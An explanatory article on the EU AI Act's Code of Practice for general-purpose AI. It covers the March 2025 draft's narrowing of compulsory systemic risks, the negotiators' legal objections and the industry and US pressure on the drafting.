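# Benifei, McNamara and the MEPs' objections to the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

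## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and the March 2025 draft Code

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and sets rules for those who develop, sell or use AI in the EU. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. The chapter is short and general, so the Act also provides for a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which describes one way to comply with the chapter.

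In March 2025 eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, about the third draft of the Code. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights and democracy, when the Act makes this compulsory. One of the eight was Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) and one of the two rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, did not sign the letter, but he joined Benifei in written questions to the Commission in early July 2025 and in a statement on 16 July, six days after the final Code came out.

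Whether the objection was right depends on a few definitions in the Act and on two measures in the draft.

### Which models fall under the extra rules

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), puts extra duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model can qualify through its capabilities or by a Commission decision.

Article 3(64) defines these "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" the most advanced general-purpose models. That is hard to measure directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A provider whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception.

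The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Most of the criteria in Annex XIII are technical, such as the number of parameters, the training data and benchmark results, but they also include how widely businesses use the model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

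### What their providers must do

Article 55 gives these providers four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models;
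- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The dispute is about the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and so about what counts as one. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition names fundamental rights and ties every systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

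Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide interpretation but create no duties.) Many of the examples concern accidents, attacks and loss of control, such as disruption of critical sectors, easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that replicate themselves. But the recital also lists negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy. It adds that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

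### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the duties in Article 55. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, at least until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that carries a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that neither follows a code nor meets such a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

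The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. It also states that a gap in the Code does not free a provider from its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A risk missing from the Code's compulsory list could therefore still fall under Article 55. In practice, though, a company that signs will organise its work around what the Code requires, which is why the list mattered to both sides.

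The Act assigned the list of systemic risks to the Code. Under Article 56, a code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the "type and nature" of systemic risks in the EU. (Article 53 sets the basic duties, mainly documentation and copyright, for all general-purpose models.) The AI Office was not sure that a voluntary code was the right place for such a list. In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code, and that the risk lists might go in its own guidelines instead.

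Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also gave the Commission two powers. The Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision it makes after a vote by a committee of member states, and so give the code "general validity" across the EU. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could use an implementing act to set common rules that would bind all providers of general-purpose models.

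The Commission no longer has the power to approve a code. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, changed several parts of the Act, and under the current *Article 56* the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes its conclusion. It can still write common rules in place of an inadequate code.

### Who wrote the drafts

The AI Office organised the process and picked 13 independent experts to write the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It required the experts to have no financial interests in the outcome. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the part on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, chaired the group on governance.

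They worked fast, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's announcement of the draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the final version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that the Commission missed this deadline and released the Code on 10 July.

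### How the risk lists changed

All three drafts named some risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic and mentioned others in weaker terms. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had six risks in the compulsory group, and the March 2025 draft had four.

| Draft | Every signatory had to treat as systemic | Further risks |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, for example major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements, harm to democratic processes or fundamental rights |
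| Second, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories "commit to considering" infrastructure failures, privacy and surveillance, illegal content, and any other large-scale harm to rights, democracy, health, security or the environment |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three groups of risks "for potential consideration" |

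The reduction from six risks to five was mostly a reorganisation, since automated AI research became part of loss of human oversight. The reduction from five to four removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

Less visibly, the third draft also dropped elections from the entry on manipulation. In the second draft, that entry covered "risks to fundamental rights or democratic values" and gave large-scale election interference as an example. The new version focused on distorting individuals' behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. Its examples were large-scale fraud, manipulation of high-stakes decision makers and exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. A manipulation campaign against voters could arguably still fit that description, but "risk to democratic processes" was now on the optional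 list.

Privacy, by contrast, was not on the compulsory list in any of the three drafts, so the third draft did not demote it from that list.

The four compulsory risks of the third draft stood in its Appendix 1.1 under the name "selected types of systemic risk" (from here on, the selected risks). Besides manipulation, they were:

- cyber offence, meaning capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
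- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning the inability to oversee autonomous models, with large-scale threats to safety or security as a possible result.

Appendix 1.2 listed the other risks in three groups that follow the wording of Article 3(65). The first was public health, safety and public security, with major accidents and critical infrastructure as examples. The second was fundamental rights: freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The third was society as a whole, which covered the environment, animal and other non-human welfare, financial stability, democratic processes, and illegal, hateful or false content. The drafters said the risks they had moved were serious but "better addressed" elsewhere in the Act or in other EU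 laws.

### What a signatory had to do about the other risks

"Optional" is the usual shorthand for Appendix 1.2, and it is not quite accurate. Under Measure II.3.1 of the Commission's third draft, a signatory had to take up all four selected risks for assessment and, where necessary, mitigation. It also had to take up any other systemic risk that met two conditions:

1. It was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose the risk. In judging this, the signatory was to consider, "as appropriate", the list in Appendix 1.2 and other material such as research, information on similar models and the views of affected groups.
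2. The risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The draft used the word "shall", so a signatory that found both conditions met had to assess the risk. But signatories made the first judgment on whether the conditions were met, and they had no duty to go through Appendix 1.2 item by item. The second condition, a link to high-impact capabilities, echoes the definition in Article 3(65). In the Commission's second draft, this link was one of several considerations that signatories could use to find more risks. The third draft required it for every further risk.

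Measure II.1.2 also treated the two lists differently. Signatories had to write a Safety and Security Framework setting out how they manage systemic risk, including how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the selected risks, the framework had to include risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, and the company had to regard at least one tier as unacceptable. The drafters' example for cyber offence was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Tiers were optional for any other risk a signatory took up. The second draft had required them for every risk a signatory identified. The drafters explained the change by saying stakeholders had told them tiers might not suit some risks.

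Tiers matter because they commit a company in advance. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), compares the unacceptable tier to a red line. Another safeguard, the duty to set out when a company will not release a model, covered every systemic risk that a signatory had taken up, from either list. The brief therefore goes too far when it argues that this duty would not reach fundamental rights either while they stayed in Appendix 1.2. But the duty did not apply to a risk the signatory never took up, and outside assessors might not catch the omission because, as CDT notes, they had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

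### An example: discrimination in hiring

Suppose dozens of software companies build recruitment tools on a provider's model that is above the 10²⁵ threshold, and employers across the EU use these tools. The model tends to rank applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from other groups, though nobody intends this.

Under the second draft, the case clearly falls within "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which covered models passing illegal patterns on to many downstream products, so the provider has to treat it as a systemic risk. The provider sets risk tiers for discrimination, including an unacceptable one, describes the mitigations for each tier, and estimates when its models might reach tiers they have not yet reached. It then works out how the model could cause the harm, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, and compares the results with its tiers. It includes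 the findings in a report on the model for the AI Office, showing the risk with and without mitigations. After release, it repeats the assessment at least every six months.

Under the third draft, the provider first considers whether the risk of discrimination is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It might well conclude that the risk is not, because older and weaker models also rank applicants unfairly. It would then not have to assess discrimination any further as a harm in its own right. The draft still lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, so the provider would have to consider it as a possible cause of other risks, such as harmful manipulation.

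If the provider decides that the risk is specific to those capabilities, much of the second draft's procedure still applies. The provider must describe at least one scenario for the harm, estimate how large the risk is, judge it against acceptance criteria and mitigate it where necessary. It does not need to use tiers, and it does not have to try to express the risk in quantitative indicators, which the draft expected only for the selected risks.

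Either way, the provider has to document which risks it selected in its report to the AI Office. The public might never see it, because the third draft required publication only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

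## Whether the draft contradicted the Act: the negotiators' reading and the drafters' reading

The negotiators sent their letter to Virkkunen two weeks after the third draft appeared. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported on the morning of Tuesday 25 March that the signatories had sent it that day. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, printed the full text in Fortune a day later and gave the same date. Only Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a different date, the end of the previous week. The 25th is the safer date because Bertuzzi was writing that day.

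The eight signatories presented themselves as representatives of the "co-legislators", meaning Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

| Signatory | Political group | Role in the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | S&D (centre left) | Rapporteur for Parliament |
| Carme Artigas | – | Led the talks for the Council during Spain's presidency |
| Axel Voss | EPP (centre right) | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee; rapporteur, legal affairs committee |
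| Deirdre Clune, former MEP | EPP | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee |
| Petar Vitanov, former MEP | S&D | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew (liberal) | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | Shadow rapporteur, internal market committee |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA | Shadow rapporteur, civil liberties committee |

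(Shadow rapporteurs follow a law for the political groups that do not lead on it.) McNamara is not on the list. He entered Parliament in July 2024, after it had passed the Act, so he was not one of the negotiators.

All four groups had pushed for the Act's adoption, as De La Feld (2025) noted in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. Their letter is therefore good evidence of what the negotiators meant, at least as they remembered it in 2025, but weaker evidence of what the Act means. The negotiators settled the text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission that leaves no full public record. A court would start from the wording, context and purpose of Article 3(65), not from a letter some of the negotiators wrote after the law had passed.

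### The argument in the letter

The signatories reasoned in five steps:

1. The definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 1 also makes the protection of fundamental rights, including democracy, a purpose of the entire Act.
2. High-impact capabilities, or size and reach, decide which models fall under the extra rules. They do not decide which risks count.
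3. Once a model falls under those rules, its provider must assess and mitigate any systemic risk it may pose. Here the signatories drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In their view the risks of such a model are inherently significant, and nobody needs to filter them again by severity.
4. Only the legislature may set the essential rules of a law, so a code of practice cannot narrow what Parliament and the Council agreed. For this they cited a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, case C-355/10.
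5. Virkkunen should make sure that the Code respects all this, and reject it if it does not.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. The signatories accused the drafters of confusing the test for models with the list of risks. Most of the harms the signatories cited don't depend on a model being exceptionally capable. For example, a provider might adopt extreme political positions, make foreign interference in elections easier, or restrict access to information, and the damage would be large because so many people and businesses rely on its model.

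### Support from civil society

CDT had made much the same case a week earlier. It objected to what it called a two-stage approach, in which a model must first qualify as one with systemic risk and each risk must then stem from the model's high-impact capabilities. It also pointed to other rules for these models that cover fundamental rights. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect those rights, and the Commission can write its own rules if a technical standard neglects fundamental rights. CDT found it perplexing that such neglect could be grounds for rejecting a standard but not a code.

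These provisions show that lawmakers wanted the chapter to protect rights, but they do not show that every risk to rights is a systemic risk. Incident reporting, for instance, is a separate duty with its own definition.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, put more weight on a model's reach. Their example was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Based on the company's statements, R1 took less computing power to train than the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it on other criteria, such as its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code, they argued, it would not have to address bias or disinformation at all. They also wrote that lawmakers deliberately copied almost all of Recital 110 from the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international text for AI developers that covers discrimination, privacy and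 threats to democratic values.

The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others (2025) later sent Virkkunen a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories, who also included Article 19 and Avaaz, were especially worried about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They argued that under the draft, providers would no longer have to investigate what risks their models pose and could instead choose risks from a menu.

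These readings of the law are not independent. Harris signed the joint letter, as did CDT's European office, where Lazaro Cabrera works. Caroli worked for Benifei for ten years, including on the Act. That makes Caroli's account of where Recital 110 came from useful, but it is an account from the negotiators' side.

### The drafters' case

When the negotiators quoted the definition of systemic risk, they left out its opening clause, which requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If this condition applies in addition to the others in Article 3(65), serious harm to fundamental rights is not enough to make a risk systemic.

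The drafters read it this way, and explained in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the compulsory list to focus on risks that meet this condition. The selected risks fit it. A model that helps a novice build a biological weapon is doing something weaker models cannot do, whereas weak models have produced biased rankings and false news stories for years.

The draft's Appendix 1.3 shows what kind of risk the drafters had in mind. Besides the link to advanced capabilities, it lists five features that should inform the choice of further risks:

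- the harm is large;
- it happens fast, perhaps faster than defences can respond;
- it cascades through systems or society;
- it is very hard to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause it.

This describes a catastrophe better than it describes discrimination, which tends to build up slowly across many small decisions.

The drafters also gave practical reasons. They did not want to lock in an "inappropriately small set" of risks or methods at a time of high uncertainty. Their online explainer, which the joint letter quotes, said they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The civil society groups replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. They were right that this reason cannot settle the matter, since what companies already do does not show what the Act requires.

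Finally, the drafters relied on other laws to deal with the risks they had moved, and on the preamble, which left providers' duties under the Act intact. On this view, the Code only gave detailed instructions for the risks that most clearly belonged under Article 55, without narrowing the law.

### What "specific to" can mean

The drafters were right that the opening clause must narrow the definition of systemic risk. If it didn't, almost any large-scale harm from a powerful model would count as a systemic risk, and the legislators would have had no reason to write the clause.

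The DSA analogy does not remove this limit. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the DSA does not define systemic risk. It lists four categories that the largest platforms must assess, including fundamental rights and elections. The AI Act does define systemic risk, but with a condition. Hacker and colleagues dislike this condition because they see no clear reason why manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. But their complaint is mainly against the Act, which suggests that even scholars who want a broader law see a limit in the text.

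It is still unclear how strict the limit is. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models do not pose it. On a looser reading, a risk qualifies if those capabilities make it substantially worse.

Recital 110 favours the looser reading. Weaker models can cause several of the harms it lists, such as bias and disinformation, and the strict reading would make those examples pointless. A recital cannot override a condition in an article, but it can help to choose between two plausible meanings of that condition.

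The reach criterion helps the negotiators less directly. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must also have a significant impact on the market, which can be due to reach. But the Commission can also designate a model because its *impact* matches that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities do not. Recital 111 likewise treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Under a strict reading, the provider of such a model would have extra duties but hardly any systemic risks to apply them to. The R1 example is strong because the draft made this problem worse. The Act refers to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models in general, while Measure II.3.1 required a link to those of the signatory's own model.

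The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with the drafters' list, which counted large-scale fraud as harmful manipulation even though fraud does not need a frontier model. If manipulation qualifies because more capable models are better at it, the same argument could apply to discrimination.

To support that argument, CDT cited a study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. The models then made judgments about the writers without being told their race. In hypothetical trials, they convicted writers of African American English 68.7% of the time and writers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Larger models understood African American English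 better but were more prejudiced against people who used it.

This is an example of a rights risk that grew with scale. It supports the looser reading but would not satisfy the strict one, because the smaller models were biased too. The study covers only one kind of bias, in American English, and its newest model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it cannot show whether the trend has continued.

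Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act never settled what systemic risk covers and left much of that decision to providers. That seems right, since the text does not clearly support the negotiators' claim that every risk to fundamental rights counts, and it does not require the strict reading either. The most defensible position between the two is that a provider must find out whether its model's advanced capabilities make discrimination or election interference substantially worse, and must act if they do.

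### Was it "entirely voluntary"?

Taken literally, the negotiators' phrase "now suddenly entirely voluntary" was wrong, because a signatory that did nothing after finding that a further risk met the conditions in Measure II.3.1 would have broken its commitment.

However, the drafters had invited the misreading by referring, in their own note on Appendix 1.2, to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which is hard to reconcile with the "shall" in the measure. Each provider also made that judgment itself, so one that preferred not to consider these risks could probably have avoided doing so. It would have been accurate to say that considering them was "largely at the provider's discretion".

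The word "suddenly" is only partly fair. Critics disagreed about when the ranking of risks began. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date it to the second draft, while Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues date it to the first. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues are right, since the first draft already had a weaker category. The demotion of discrimination and elections and the compulsory capability test were new in March 2025.

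### Whether a code can narrow the Act

In case C-355/10, Parliament had asked the Court of Justice to strike down a 2010 Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted the decision as a supplement to the Schengen Borders Code, the law on border control. The decision allowed guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, and it contained rules on rescue and on where to take the people rescued. The Court annulled it in 2012, ruling that only the legislature could grant such powers because they required political choices and could seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

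One part of the judgment supports the negotiators' reading better than the paragraph they cited. The Council had described some of the rules as non-binding guidelines. The Court did not accept that description, because the rules formed part of the operational plan for each patrol, which the guards had to follow. By the same logic, calling a code "voluntary" does not settle whether it is binding.

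The Code is nevertheless a very different kind of text from the 2010 decision, which was an implementing measure under pre-Lisbon Treaty rules. Chamon (2013) sees the case as equally important for delegated acts, in which the Commission supplements a law. The Code was neither an implementing measure nor a delegated act. Independent experts wrote it, companies could decline to sign it, and it left the duty in Article 55 in place.

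The principle would have mattered more if the Commission had used the power it then had to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, because a binding EU decision would have backed a narrow list. So the case was a reasonable warning to Virkkunen about what she might approve, but it did not show that the draft itself was unlawful.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters named the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" platforms. This is a weak legal argument because, as the joint letter points out, Article 55 has no exception for systemic risks that another law also covers. The drafters did not need the argument for risks that are not systemic.

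As policy it deserves a closer look, and CDT went through the laws in detail.

The rules on AI systems apply to products, not to the models inside them, and the main duties cover only high-risk products. Recruitment tools are on the high-risk list, so each software company in the hiring example would have to check its tool for bias. But it would be responsible only for risks that it can reduce through the design of its tool or through technical information, and it cannot retrain the provider's model. The draft also did not oblige the provider to tell the company what had been done to detect bias in the training data. CDT concludes that the burden would fall on companies that cannot fix the problem. This is a little too pessimistic, since they could filter the outputs or switch to another model. Still, dozens of companies would be looking for a flaw that the provider could look for once.

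The other three laws cover less:

- The GDPR protects personal data, but whether a given model falls under it depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
- The DSA does require assessments of risks to fundamental rights and elections, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only sells access to a model is not covered.
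- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated gatekeepers and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

Carey sees a similar gap between models and systems, where a product can spread a systemic risk and escape real oversight because it is not on the high-risk list. The gap therefore existed, and was smallest for hiring and other high-risk uses. It was largest for a general chatbot that misleads voters, which might fall under none of the assessment duties the drafters had in mind.

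### The first replies

A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and would not take a position on approving the Code until it had seen the final draft. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, acknowledged the letter's strong wording about the scope of the law and its suggestions for improving the text. She said the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone involved as they wrote the final version. Neither she nor the spokesperson defended or abandoned the draft's reading of Article 3(65). No formal answer from Virkkunen appears to be public.

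Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office on the day they sent the letter, and he told Meyer afterwards that he thought their points "have been considered". He was less satisfied a month later. Parliament's internal market committee debated the Code on 28 April, and Szczepanski (2025) reported the next day in *AI Act* that Benifei still thought the Commission was lightening developers' obligations and that he wanted substantial changes before publication.

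## Pressure from companies and the US government

The negotiators thought the third draft's requirements for AI companies were too weak, but most of the companies that commented publicly thought they were too strict, and the US government sided with those companies. Critics therefore suspected that the drafters had given in to pressure.

### What the companies objected to

Meta objected most strongly. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, told an event in Brussels on 4 February 2025 that the Code went beyond the AI Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable", and that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood (Kroet, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, 2025). Google's Kent Walker objected in particular to the rules on copyright and on outside testing of models, and said it was too soon to tell whether Google would sign (Haeck, *EU rules for advanced AI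 are step in wrong direction, Google says*, 10 February 2025).

Both were talking about the second draft. The lobby group CCIA Europe (2024) had already complained that this draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected when they negotiated the Act, and that the Code could become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning their decisions. Three months later the negotiators also used the word "undemocratic" when they criticized the third draft. CCIA Europe and the negotiators both accused the drafters of rewriting a settled law, but in opposite directions.

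The companies' best example of the code going beyond the Act was external testing. The third draft still required independent assessors to examine models with systemic risk. Microsoft correctly said in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It also thought there were too few qualified assessors. A voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum, but this makes it less attractive to sign. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, warned that signatories would be worse off than companies that didn't sign.

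The second complaint was about paperwork. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper, Google objected that reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work. Google sent the paper to the German finance ministry on 17 February, according to the German lobby register (2025). It also feared that detailed disclosure would expose trade secrets and create security risks. Microsoft wanted to report only confirmed serious incidents, not "near-misses". It also opposed a duty to submit risk forecasts and mitigation plans four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, when training would often still be under way.

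Microsoft also wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks. According to its own register entry (2025), it sent its paper to the German economy ministry on 8 April, after the drafters had already removed discrimination from the list. Microsoft argued that harmful manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on the product built on the model, and was partly banned by another article of the Act. In a paper attached to *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), eight industry groups from Central and Eastern Europe agreed that nobody could assess manipulation at the level of the model. They also called loss of control a largely theoretical risk. Without manipulation and loss of control, only cyber offence and weapons risks would have been left on the list.

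*A Code of Practice that works for Europe* was an open letter from European digital associations, dated 1 April. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported twelve signatories, while the copy on the Czech industry confederation's website lists fifteen. The associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient". They warned that unnecessary burdens could delay AI deployment in the EU, and they wanted legal certainty for European companies that adapt other companies' models.

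In July, 45 European companies, including SAP, Airbus and Spotify, went further and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, according to TechFinitive's *Google signs EU AI code despite concerns*. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the French model developer Mistral also asked for a two-year delay and that the Commission refused.

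### Why Hugging Face disagreed with the larger companies

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, also disliked the compulsory list, but for a different reason. In *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the third draft, it accepted that cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and mitigate. Judging by the models and research of early 2025, it thought the evidence for the other three selected risks was too weak, and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

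Hugging Face worried that small and open developers would find it harder to comply than large companies. A large company can produce tests that look relevant to a vaguely defined risk, while small and open developers depend on shared methods and published evidence. Hugging Face suggested moving the three risks to the optional list at least until the Code's next review.

In its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), it argued instead that the main danger was unintentional harm from companies deploying immature AI at enormous scale, such as outages caused by faulty AI-written code or biases that add up when many services use the same model. It also suspected that the list followed the priorities of a few large developers, because several of them had already published safety frameworks on the same subjects.

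This is close to the negotiators' concern with reach, but Hugging Face took a more qualified view of whether assessing discrimination should stay compulsory. It considered discrimination better grounded than most of the listed risks, but doubted that a provider could measure it in a model apart from a particular use.

### What the US government did

Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules at the Paris AI summit on 11 February, a week after Kaplan's speech. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), he called for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangles it". Meyer quotes him warning European countries that "tightening the screws" on US technology companies would be a "terrible mistake".

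President Trump had already called EU technology rules "a form of taxation" in January. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, adds that a February order threatened tariffs on governments that tax or fine large technology companies. These threats covered European digital policy in general. In his Brussels speech, Kaplan linked them to Meta's own complaints, saying the company would make sure the administration understood "what we experience", as Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*.

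The US government's known intervention against the Code itself came in April, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

Haeck (2025) obtained the text and, in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, quotes the mission's complaint that several elements of the Code "are not found in the AI Act". This was also the companies' main argument. According to a single anonymous person quoted in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the mission had a more drastic demand, that the EU halt the rollout of the entire Act until it had dealt with US concerns.

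Benifei, who also chaired Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, had told Meyer a month earlier that there was American pressure. He said it would be "very naive" to try to satisfy the Trump administration this way, "because it would never be enough". The April letter supports that prediction, since the drafters had just shortened the compulsory list and loosened other requirements, and the mission still opposed the result. Chatham House notes that after the EU and the US reached a trade deal that summer, the US commerce secretary did not rule out further talks about what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies".

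The Commission publicly stood by the Code, as the title of Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* indicates. In Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (2025), an AI Office official said that American companies had not changed their attitude to the Code under the new administration, and that the Code was late because participants had asked for longer consultations.

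### The evidence that pressure changed the draft

Benifei told Meyer only that the political climate might have something to do with the weaker text. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". De La Feld reported that Reporters Without Borders left the drafting on 2 April, partly because of industry's "exorbitant" weight in it.

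Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl did the most detailed work on this. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Their report came out on 30 April.

They found that model providers had better access than other participants. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources said the promised minutes never reached them. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van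 der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said they were told at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, since providers have to apply the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. CCIA told Haeck that providers were only 5 percent of the roughly 1,000 participants. But their share is a poor measure of their influence when a few participants talk to the chairs and the rest vote on questions. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity "through the same channels", which is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend.

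The investigators found that Google and Microsoft, two of the largest providers, used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional risks. The third draft made that change, and the negotiators later objected to it. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated or copied a common text, but it does not show why the drafters agreed.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that someone at a workshop for civil society on 24 March spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker. If the speaker was one of the drafters or an official, the remark suggests that competitiveness played a part as well as the law. It still doesn't explain the change to discrimination in particular.

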